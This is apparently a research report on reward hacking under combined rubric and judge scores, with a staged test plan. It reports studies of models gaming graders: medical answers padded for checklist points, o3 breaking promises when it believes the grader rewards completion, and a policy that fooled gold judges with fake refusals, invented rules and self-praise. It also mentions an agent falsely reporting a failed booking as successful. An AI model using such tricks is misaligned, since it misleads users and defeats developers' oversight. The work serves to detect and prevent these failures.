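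*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what a developer can measure. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the answers of some starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when this correlation breaks down under optimisation and the resulting policy does poorly by the true reward. Because the definition requires a good correlation on ordinary answers, finding one isn't evidence that hacking won't happen.

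### Compression and the types of Goodhart effect

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) brings these problems together in its proxy compression hypothesis, which attributes reward hacking to three forces. An evaluator compresses many aspects of quality into a simple score, so very different answers can get the same number. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards answers that the evaluator overrates. The policy and evaluator may also adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

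In a combined score, each judge reduces an answer to one number, and a rule then combines the two numbers into one. If the rule takes the mean, an answer that scores 0.6 for culture and 1.0 for logic gets 0.8, the same as one that scores 0.9 for culture and 0.7 for logic, so training rewards them equally.

Wahi points out that compression alone doesn't prove that hacking will occur, since a single number can preserve exactly the ranking a task needs. The hypothesis works better as a checklist of causes than as a prediction. It also applies outside training. In one of Wahi's examples, an automatic prompt revision copied a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent but didn't change the system's precision in identifying defects.

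*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is optimised. All four can occur in the farewell example.

| Type | What goes wrong | In the farewell example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours lucky errors along with quality | Of two equally good answers, the one that the judges happened to overrate wins |
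| Extremal | The measure works in the normal range but not at extremes | The policy writes vaguer answers than any in the test set |
| Causal | An action raises the measure without affecting the target | Politer wording raises the culture score of the same wrong advice |
| Adversarial | An agent with other aims exploits the measure | A model that has learned what the judges reward writes for the judges |

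Random error in the score causes the regressional type of Goodhart effect. The problem is mainly causal when the policy learns to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure, for example by using politer wording. The extremal type can occur when a property that the score doesn't check accompanies high scores in ordinary answers but not in the answers that training produces. A less noisy judge reduces the regressional effect but does little to stop the policy from gaining points through politer wording.

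### A checklist that made medical advice worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured what happens when a policy can earn easy points under a weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on health questions, each with a checklist of typically 20 to 30 criteria. A judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of these verdicts.

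The researchers evaluated the model on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, using two measures. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, similar to the checklists used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria assess whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

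Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model on 300 questions, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 of 300. A developer who looked only at coverage, the kind of score most published work reports, would have seen steady improvement.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the emergency referral in long or unclear text.

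The researchers could detect the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference, because the checklist had no criterion against it. A policy could therefore drop the most important recommendation, name one more checklist item and still score higher. A developer can run the same check on a culture-and-logic score with a few hundred edits.

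### What did and did not restore appropriateness

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. All figures in the table are for the 4-billion-parameter model, and those for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, maximum answer length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
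| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but hardly changed appropriateness, which suggests that long answers were not the main cause of the drop. Two weaker KL penalties left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9. The strong penalty restored most of it, but mainly by preventing the model from learning, since coverage rose by less than 2 points and answers stayed close in length to the untrained model's.

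Switching the evaluator to GPT-5.6 Luna didn't change the conclusion either. It gave much lower marks than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main evaluator, but ranked the models in nearly the same order. The judge that supplied the reward during training stayed the same. The researchers also tried an evaluator from the same family as the training judge. It measured a coverage gain of 17.7 points and an appropriateness loss of 8.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured a gain of 5.5 and a loss of 28.1. A developer who checks the result with a model from the training judge's family may therefore miss most of the loss in appropriateness.

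When the researchers grouped the criteria without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if all its criteria held, appropriateness rose by 8.9 points, recovering about a third of the loss. Satisfying a criterion always adds the same amount to a sum, but in a group the expected gain is proportional to the probability that all the other criteria hold. If a group has three other criteria and each independently holds half the time, satisfying the fourth adds, on average, only an eighth of what it would add if the others always held.

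ProRubric, the researchers' proposed method, also rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. It adds a failure clause, which withholds credit for the whole group under a stated condition. In one case, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric reduces 32 criteria to four groups, which cover urgent care, possible causes, the expected examination and clear communication. The urgent care group earns no credit if the answer presents the situation as not urgent.

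ProRubric reached 36.8 for appropriateness, 10.8 points above the weighted sum but still 17.3 below the untrained model. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the groups' scores still being added together, so writing more is still rewarded. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The untrained model scored high on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that met few of the coverage criteria.

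In medicine, asking the judge for a single overall score on the same checklist worked as well as ProRubric, which complicates the case for strict grouping. In each of the better methods, no criterion earns points on its own. This conflicts with this report's earlier advice to score each criterion separately and let software calculate the total. That advice still makes sense for reporting and diagnosis, because separate scores show how the total came about. In training, however, they also give the policy a separate reward for each criterion. A single overall score removes these separate rewards, but the developer then no longer knows how the judge weighs the criteria.

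### Fields with smaller losses or none

To compare fields, the researchers used four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. With the weighted sum as the reward, the score on these criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. It rose by 16.0 points in writing, and the researchers don't know why.

The type of criterion seems to matter. In medicine, a policy could earn points just by naming things. The science criteria required derivations, and 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the reward unchanged. Science answers still got worse by the general measure, because the reward also gave credit for correct but unrequested material. But the fields differ in both their tasks and their checklists, and four fields are too few to tell which difference explains the results.

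Judges also disagreed about whether some of these changes were harmful. When two judge models compared answers without a rubric, both usually preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine and the trained model's in dialogue and writing. But in science, among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer about 1 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose it 90 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness of the trained model's answers than to their length.

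A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both coverage and appropriateness, rather than physicians. Because the same judge scored both, the opposite trends can't come from differences between evaluators, but they don't show that patients would be worse off. On answers that physicians had labelled, the model agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score), but it did clearly worse on criteria about complex responses. The 28-point drop is much too large to dismiss as noise, though its exact size depends on the judge.

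### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar reversal in May, but they attribute it to rubrics that leave out important faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and distinguished the training judge's errors from gaps in the rubric.

A panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. The judge's error rate is the share of these that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent over the medical run and from 63 to 75 percent over the science run. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

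The two judges made the same types of error in similar proportions. In about a third of the errors, they gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In another third, they inferred something the answer didn't state, much as logic judges fill in missing premises. In the rest, they accepted something related but less specific. The better judge therefore made fewer errors that the policy could exploit, but it still made every type.

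With the weak judge, the training score did not reveal this problem, because it was still at or near its highest value at the end of the run, long after the panel's score had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found another signal in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without it. This difference shrank while training was improving the policy, and stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

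Overall quality declined even with the strong judge. Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the medical rubric, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The researchers suspect that the content of the rubrics is responsible. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the share of criteria for including things that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of criteria for avoiding things that it met fell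 slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, because they didn't train on a repaired rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is mainly about how to combine criteria, but one of its experiments helps to settle the disagreement. The researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Under the ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping had achieved. With the same criterion added, ProRubric reached 43.1, and the checklist that the judge marked with one overall score reached 44.1. The experiment overstates the benefit of this repair, because the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Still, both explanations seem to be right. Under the weighted sum, the policy can make up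 for a missing decision by meeting easy criteria, and the gaps in the checklist determine what else it can neglect.

### Learning to please the grader

A policy can exploit a score without representing the judges. If vague answers earn more reward, training makes them more common. A stronger possibility is reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

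A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing tasks while the developer's leadership values honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

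They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents said the grader rewards task completion, and 9 percent if they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The growing gap suggests that training had made the model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

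It isn't clear how general this effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and didn't find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on how, or how much, a developer trains the model.

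*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, unlike a trick that suits only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test such arguments.

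If the hypothesis is right, it weakens one argument for using several judges. Faustino expected a panel to be harder to fool than a single judge, which seems reasonable for a trick aimed at one judge. But training against many judges on many tasks may also do more to reinforce a general strategy of inferring what each judge rewards. A policy with that strategy could score well on every test that resembles the judges, including the developer's own validation set.

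### The four farewell answers under pressure

A small calculation shows how these mechanisms could act on the farewell answers. Suppose that a policy gives W, X, Y and Z equally often, and that a developer trains it on the equal mean of the culture and logic scores, minus a KL penalty of strength λ. The policy that earns the most then gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(combined score / λ).

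A smaller λ weakens the penalty and increases optimisation pressure. The last column uses the invented panel's acceptance rates (85 percent for W and Y, 25 percent for X and 40 percent for Z).

| Penalty λ | Share of answers that are Z | Average combined score | Average share of the panel who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 0.725 | 58.8% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 0.740 | 59.3% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 0.775 | 54.1% |
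| 0.02 | 92% | 0.796 | 43.7% |

Light optimisation pressure helps slightly, because it removes more of X, the worst answer. Stronger pressure replaces Y and W with Z, and acceptance falls well below its starting point while the score keeps rising. Before training, the combined score and the panel's acceptance have a weak positive correlation of 0.19, so this later drop in acceptance would count as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.

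Z benefits from all the mechanisms. The culture judge overrates it by 0.2. A policy can raise its logic score by deleting claims and becoming vaguer, which is easier than improving its advice because that requires knowledge of the custom. Neither judge checks whether the user learns what to do with the gift.

The medical models became long-winded, whereas this policy would become vague, probably because the two scores reward different things. The medical checklists mostly gave credit for including things, so adding material was an easy way to raise the score. A logic judge mostly deducts marks for faults, so the easiest improvement is to say less. A developer can often predict how a model will exploit a score by asking which edit would raise it while requiring the least knowledge.

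If the developer uses the minimum of the two scores instead of the mean, the policy in the same calculation with λ = 0.02 chooses Y 99 percent of the time. But the calculation allows only four answers, and a real policy can write new ones, including vague answers that score higher than Y even under the minimum.

None of the training studies in this section combined cultural appropriateness with logical consistency. They used medical, scientific, dialogue and writing checklists, or coding tasks. The collapse on a cultural test described earlier is a closer match, because one of the rewards there combined cultural fit, social fit and politeness, but that reward did not include a logic score. The drift towards Z is therefore a prediction, and a developer would have to optimise the actual score to find out whether and how soon it happens.

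## Testing the combined score under optimisation

A developer can find out whether a policy drifts towards answers like Z by optimising the combined score and measuring the result. The test below does this in stages, from simple edits to a training run. At each stage, the developer compares the score with measurements not used in the optimisation. The cheaper stages come first, so the developer can reject a bad score before paying for training.

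### A plan with a failure threshold

The developer first writes down the intended use, the gold measures, the number of test questions and the results that will count as failure. For example, the plan might say that a system will choose the best of 16 answers to questions about German office etiquette. The score fails if people accept the chosen answers no more often than randomly chosen ones. It also fails if the results can't rule out a 5-point fall in acceptance between best-of-16 and best-of-64. Testing best-of-64 leaves a safety margin because it applies more optimisation pressure than the system will.

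Without a written threshold, a developer can explain away almost any fall, for instance by pointing to another measure that did not fall. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad score will pass by luck. If the chance is 5 percent per attempt, a developer who makes ten attempts with fresh samples, changing the score slightly each time without improving it, has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. The developer is then using the gold measure to select the score, and should therefore hold back one set of questions and use it only for the final version.

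### Three gold measures

The test needs a separate gold measure for each property and a third for the whole answer.

- Culture: native raters from the reference group say whether they would accept the advice.
- Logic: a formal verifier checks arguments that translate cleanly into formulas, and people trained in analysing arguments check the rest. They also count relevant claims, so that an empty answer can't pass as good reasoning.
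- Overall: other members of the reference group say whether they would want to receive this answer, without seeing either rubric.

The third measure matters because an answer can score well on both cultural appropriateness and logical consistency and still be a poor reply. Similarly, the medical answers in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues did better on the rubric but worse overall. Having different people give the overall verdict also prevents the culture ratings from influencing it.

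Raters should see answers from all stages in random order, without scores or any sign of how the system chose them. Otherwise they may expect the heavily optimised answers to be better or worse.

People can't rate every answer in a long training run, so a stronger model can rate answers between human checks. A panel of models can also do this, but Mahmoud and colleagues counted an error only when every member rejected the training judge's verdict, which probably underestimates the error rate.

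### Edits before any optimisation

Next, the developer edits existing answers in ways a policy might discover and records how the combined score changes. In the clinical study, such edits revealed a bad incentive before training. The table shows invented average changes for 200 answers like Y, with the two scores weighted equally.

| Edit | Culture score | Logic score | Combined score | Effect on real quality |
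|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two sentences of warm thanks | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.03 | None |
| Delete the reason for the advice | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.04 | Worse |
| Replace the advice with "do what feels comfortable" | −0.12 | +0.20 | +0.04 | Much worse |
| Change "open it now" to "open it at home" | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.05 | Much worse |

Giving the wrong advice lowers the score by only 0.05, and the other edits in the table can more than offset that. If the effects are additive, an answer that gives the wrong advice, thanks everyone warmly and offers no reason scores 0.02 higher than the original. The developer should therefore test combinations of edits as well as single ones. If the score rewards such a combination, the developer should fix it before proceeding.

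### Best-of-N in four steps

The developer then generates 256 answers to each test question and uses the combined score to choose one from the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and all 256. A random pick serves as the baseline.

Researchers usually measure this pressure by the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the original policy. For best-of-N selection it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

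where the logarithm is natural and the unit is the nat. Because the bound grows with the logarithm of N, it makes sense to multiply N by four at each step instead of adding a fixed number.

| N | KL bound (nats) | Largest possible gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 3.02 |

The last column comes from a result in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). If quality is normally distributed, a policy with KL divergence K can improve it by at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the score is. Going from 64 to 256 answers raises this limit by only half a standard deviation, so even a moderate flaw in the score can outweigh the benefit.

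*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to models with continuous outputs. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the N, which is usually true of long free-form answers. It can be far too high when a policy has few likely answers. If a policy could give only W, X, Y and Z, each equally often, best-of-256 would almost always return Z under the equal mean. The true divergence would then be log 4, or 1.39 nats, instead of the 4.55 given by the formula, and it would stay there however large N became.

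If a model supplies the gold scores, the developer can use all the answers at every step. Sort the n answers to a question from the lowest to the highest combined score, and let g₍ᵢ₎ be the gold score of the answer in position i. The expected gold score of best-of-N is

G(N) = Σ C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N) · g₍ᵢ₎, summed from i = N to n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weight on each answer is the chance that it would win in a random group of N. This estimate is much less noisy than one draw per question. When N equals n, though, there is only one possible group, so the developer should generate more than 256 answers if the budget allows.

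With human raters, this would mean rating all 256 answers to every question. Rating only the winners is cheaper. For 300 questions, people would rate at most 1,500 answers, including the random picks, out of the 76,800 that the judges score.

### What such curves have looked like

Researchers had often seen answers get worse when they optimised a reward model too hard, but the cost of human labels made the effect difficult to measure carefully. To avoid that cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the gold measure and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. When they optimised the small models' scores, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the change in the gold score followed

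R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

In this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at N = 16, the whole gain would be gone by about N = 4,200. A developer who stops at the first small dip may therefore think the score has levelled off when the decline has only begun.

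*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, in which log d replaces the second d, also fits these methods well. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't prevent the decline.

Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure, and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against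 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain, but the growth was clearly very slow. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, their theory implies that 500 times as much data would raise the best achievable score by only about 37 percent. These results apply to a reward model or a learned combining rule, but not directly to judges that work from written instructions.

All of these studies used a model as the gold measure. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with policy training as future work. A developer can therefore expect a peak but can't use a published formula to predict where it will occur.

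### When the combined score rises and culture falls

The table uses invented figures to show what the four steps might produce for the etiquette questions. The combined score is the unweighted mean of the two judges' scores, and each gold column shows the average share of raters who accept the answer on that measure.

| N | Combined score | Culture judge | Culture gold | Logic judge | Logic gold | Overall gold |
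|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.77 | **0.70** | 0.89 | 0.78 | **0.69** |
| 64 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The combined score rises at every step, but people's acceptance of the cultural advice falls after N = 16 and ends below its starting point. Averaging the two gold columns would hide this decline, because the average is slightly higher at N = 256 (0.68) than at the start (0.66), even though the overall verdict fell from 0.60 to 0.55.

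The proxy–gold gap is the amount by which the proxy overrates a policy. For culture, it is 0.04 at the start, 0.07 at N = 16 and 0.26 at N = 256. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against interpreting the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter than the other. Their warning sign is divergence, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. A constant bias in either judge can't cause divergence, because it shifts that judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount. But the gold judge's errors could change as the answers change, so people still need to check any divergence between two models.

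Yang and colleagues also report the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the proxy marks as satisfied but the gold judge rejects. The opposite error is an underclaim. If all criteria have equal weight, the proxy–gold gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the underclaim fraction, so the gap can be zero even when there are many errors in both directions. In one of their comparisons, underclaims never exceeded 3.1 percent, so nearly all of the gap came from overclaims.

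The same counts also apply to whole answers. Suppose the culture judge passes any answer it scores at 0.7 or above, and the panel accepts an answer if most of its members do. At N = 16, the panel rejects 90 of 300 chosen answers and the judge passes 33 of those 90, so the overclaim fraction is 33/300, or 11 percent. At N = 256, the panel rejects 129 and the judge passes 81 of them, so the fraction is 27 percent.

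The false-pass rate, which divides by the rejected answers instead, rises from 37 to 63 percent. This rate is better for evaluating the judge, since it doesn't change just because a policy produces more bad answers. The overclaim fraction is more useful for predicting how many bad answers users will receive with the judge's approval.

### Over-crediting that agreement hides

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that the false-pass rate matters more than overall agreement. They compared two rubrics for judging whether an AI agent had completed a customer-service task. In one case, the booking system returned an error, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge passed the agent when using a generic rubric but failed it when using one developed from examples with known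 outcomes.

Of 62 test cases, 52 were real failures. The judge passed 9 of these with the generic rubric and 6 with the new one, and it rejected 8 of the 10 real successes with either rubric. A rule that marked every case as a failure had the highest accuracy, at 84 percent, although it could never identify a success.

The paper describes 6 against 9 as "roughly half as often", but the reduction is one third and rests on a difference of three cases. With so few failures, the 95 percent interval for 6 out of 52 is about 5 to 23 percent. The example supports reporting the false-pass rate separately, but it is weak evidence that the new rubric is better. It also shows that a developer needs many known failures, since a test set of mostly good answers provides little evidence of over-crediting.

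Error rates on ordinary answers can be much lower than those under optimisation. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 percent of all medical criteria before training, and at least 39 percent of newly credited criteria during training. The two rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable, but the second reflects what the policy was learning to exploit. A developer can calculate the second rate at each checkpoint from only the verdicts that have changed from fail to pass.

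### How many questions the test needs

Each question supplies an answer at every step, so the developer can compare the answers to the same question and average the differences. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of questions must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between questions. Suppose that ten people rate each answer and that s is 0.30. Detecting a 5-point fall then takes 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 280 questions.

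With 300 questions, the 95 percent margin of error on a change is about 3.4 points. The fall in culture from 0.70 to 0.64 in the table would have an interval from 2.6 to 9.4 points, a clear decline. A fall of 3 points would have an interval from −0.4 to 6.4. This isn't statistically significant, but the score would still fail under the plan because the data can't rule out a 5-point fall. If "no significant decline" counted as a pass, using fewer questions would make the test easier to pass.

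For a given number of ratings, covering more questions is usually more efficient than having more raters per answer. If raters split 80 to 20 on a typical answer, one rater per answer on about 1,200 questions gives the same precision as a full panel, with 1,200 ratings per step instead of 2,800. But a single rating can't show whether most people accept a particular answer, so some questions should keep a full panel.

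The developer should name the main comparison in advance. Testing four steps on three measures makes 12 comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the number of questions needed from 280 to about 500. These numbers apply to each culture separately, because a pooled sample could show no change while acceptance rises in one country and falls in another.

### A training run

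A score intended for training also needs to be tested in a training run, because training can make rare answers common. The developer saves a copy of the policy every 20 to 25 steps and has the stand-in model grade each copy's answers to questions outside the training set. People grade the answers from the first copy, the last copy and the copy the stand-in scored highest.

Yang and colleagues ran such checks while training Qwen3-8B on medical checklists. The gold judge's score on a separate test rose to 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72 percent. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. A developer who measured only at the end of training would have missed that the policy had been better earlier.

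KL divergence is a poor way to compare a training run with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence for the same improvement, and that both the gains and the later decline came at higher values. Passing with best-of-256, at 4.55 nats, doesn't show that training to 4.55 nats is safe. The two methods looked more alike when plotted by proxy score, so the developer should plot the gold score against the combined score, with the combined score on the horizontal axis.

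A short run is useful for rejecting a bad score early. It can't show that a score is safe to optimise for longer, because some exploits take hundreds of steps to appear.

### Reward hacking with a planted bias

In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to study when this happens. They planted a known bias in the reward:

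reward = ordinary judge's score + α · b,

where b is 1 if an answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Because they knew the bonus, they could subtract it and see how the ordinary score changed.

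They dated the start of hacking to the step when the average bonus exceeded a threshold and the planted feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent starting step.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. A test that stopped at step 200 would have missed three of the six. Hacking did not appear with blessing phrases in the instruction task or with the fixed format in the health task. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely by chance, and that longer training might have changed the result.

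Hacking began sooner for features that were already more strongly associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association during the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is 1 if good and bad answers are equally likely to contain the feature. Particular words and blessing phrases had ratios of about 0.9 to 1.1, and hacking began by step 116. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and hacking began only after step 450. Once hacking had begun, it spread more slowly for the fixed format, which the model could produce in only 66 percent of trials even when asked, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. These patterns are tentative because there were only six runs, but a developer can take both measurements before a long run to decide which exploits to look for first.

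Training with the planted self-praise bias made the policy worse at following instructions, but a general benchmark did not reveal the damage. On a test of instruction following, the policy trained with the bias scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without it. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a model, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher (10.5 against 8.5).

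Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that reads the training logs without access to the planted bonus. It can compare early and late answers, run its own calculations and test its suspicions. The better version identified all six cases. Its timing was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the run with the fixed format, where hacking spread gradually. Two simpler monitors, which looked at a few answers from one step at a time, missed three of the six, even though the second was also shown the reward score. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

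A developer can use the planted bias to check the test itself. For example, the developer could add 0.3 to the culture score whenever an answer thanks the givers, then repeat the best-of-N steps and the training run. If the gold measures and the detector don't reveal this known fault, a clean result for the real score is only weak evidence that the score is sound.

### Policies that fooled the gold judge

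A stronger model is a convenient gold measure, but policies can learn to fool it too. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, then trained policies against the small judges. Some of the small judges reasoned before scoring and others scored directly.

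The policies trained against the direct judges showed the familiar pattern of eventually earning nearly the maximum reward from the training judge but low scores from the gold judge. The policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with both. Their gold scores rose slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. This would look like success by the test described so far.

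The researchers then read the answers of one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B. When a user asked for a short essay on personal habits, the policy generated a refusal stating that a platform rule forbade such writing. It then added a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. All the answers they inspected, more than 100, used the same strategy.

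The researchers had already warned against such tricks in the judge's instructions. They added warnings describing this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to recognise it. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. In creative writing, the policy beat the benchmark's baseline answers about 90 percent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

The small judges' agreement with the gold judge did not predict that the policies trained with them would fail. A direct judge with question-specific rubrics reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, yet the policy trained with it visibly failed. The policy trained with a reasoning judge, which reached 0.86, received high scores from the gold judge that it did not deserve.

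Part of the explanation may be that the reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the written reasoning, the resulting policies fooled only the training judge, and the gold judge gave them low scores. A model that has helped to train the judges is therefore a poor choice of gold judge. But GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and was fooled anyway, so choosing an unrelated model isn't enough.

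Human readers would have noticed at once that the policy was refusing to answer. The developer should have people read a random sample of answers at every stage, including stages where all the curves look good. If a trick appears in one answer in ten, a sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including it. For the etiquette questions, the native raters' scores and the overall verdict serve the same purpose, as long as they come from people and not from a model playing people from Germany.

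### Stronger optimisers, new cultures and later models

A pass shows only that the score held up under the amount of optimisation the developer applied. A longer run or a better training method may find answers that 256 samples and a few hundred steps did not. The policy doesn't have to be more capable than the judge to fool it, since an 8-billion-parameter model learned to fool gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a smaller one, but they compared only two sizes, both from the GPT-3 series.

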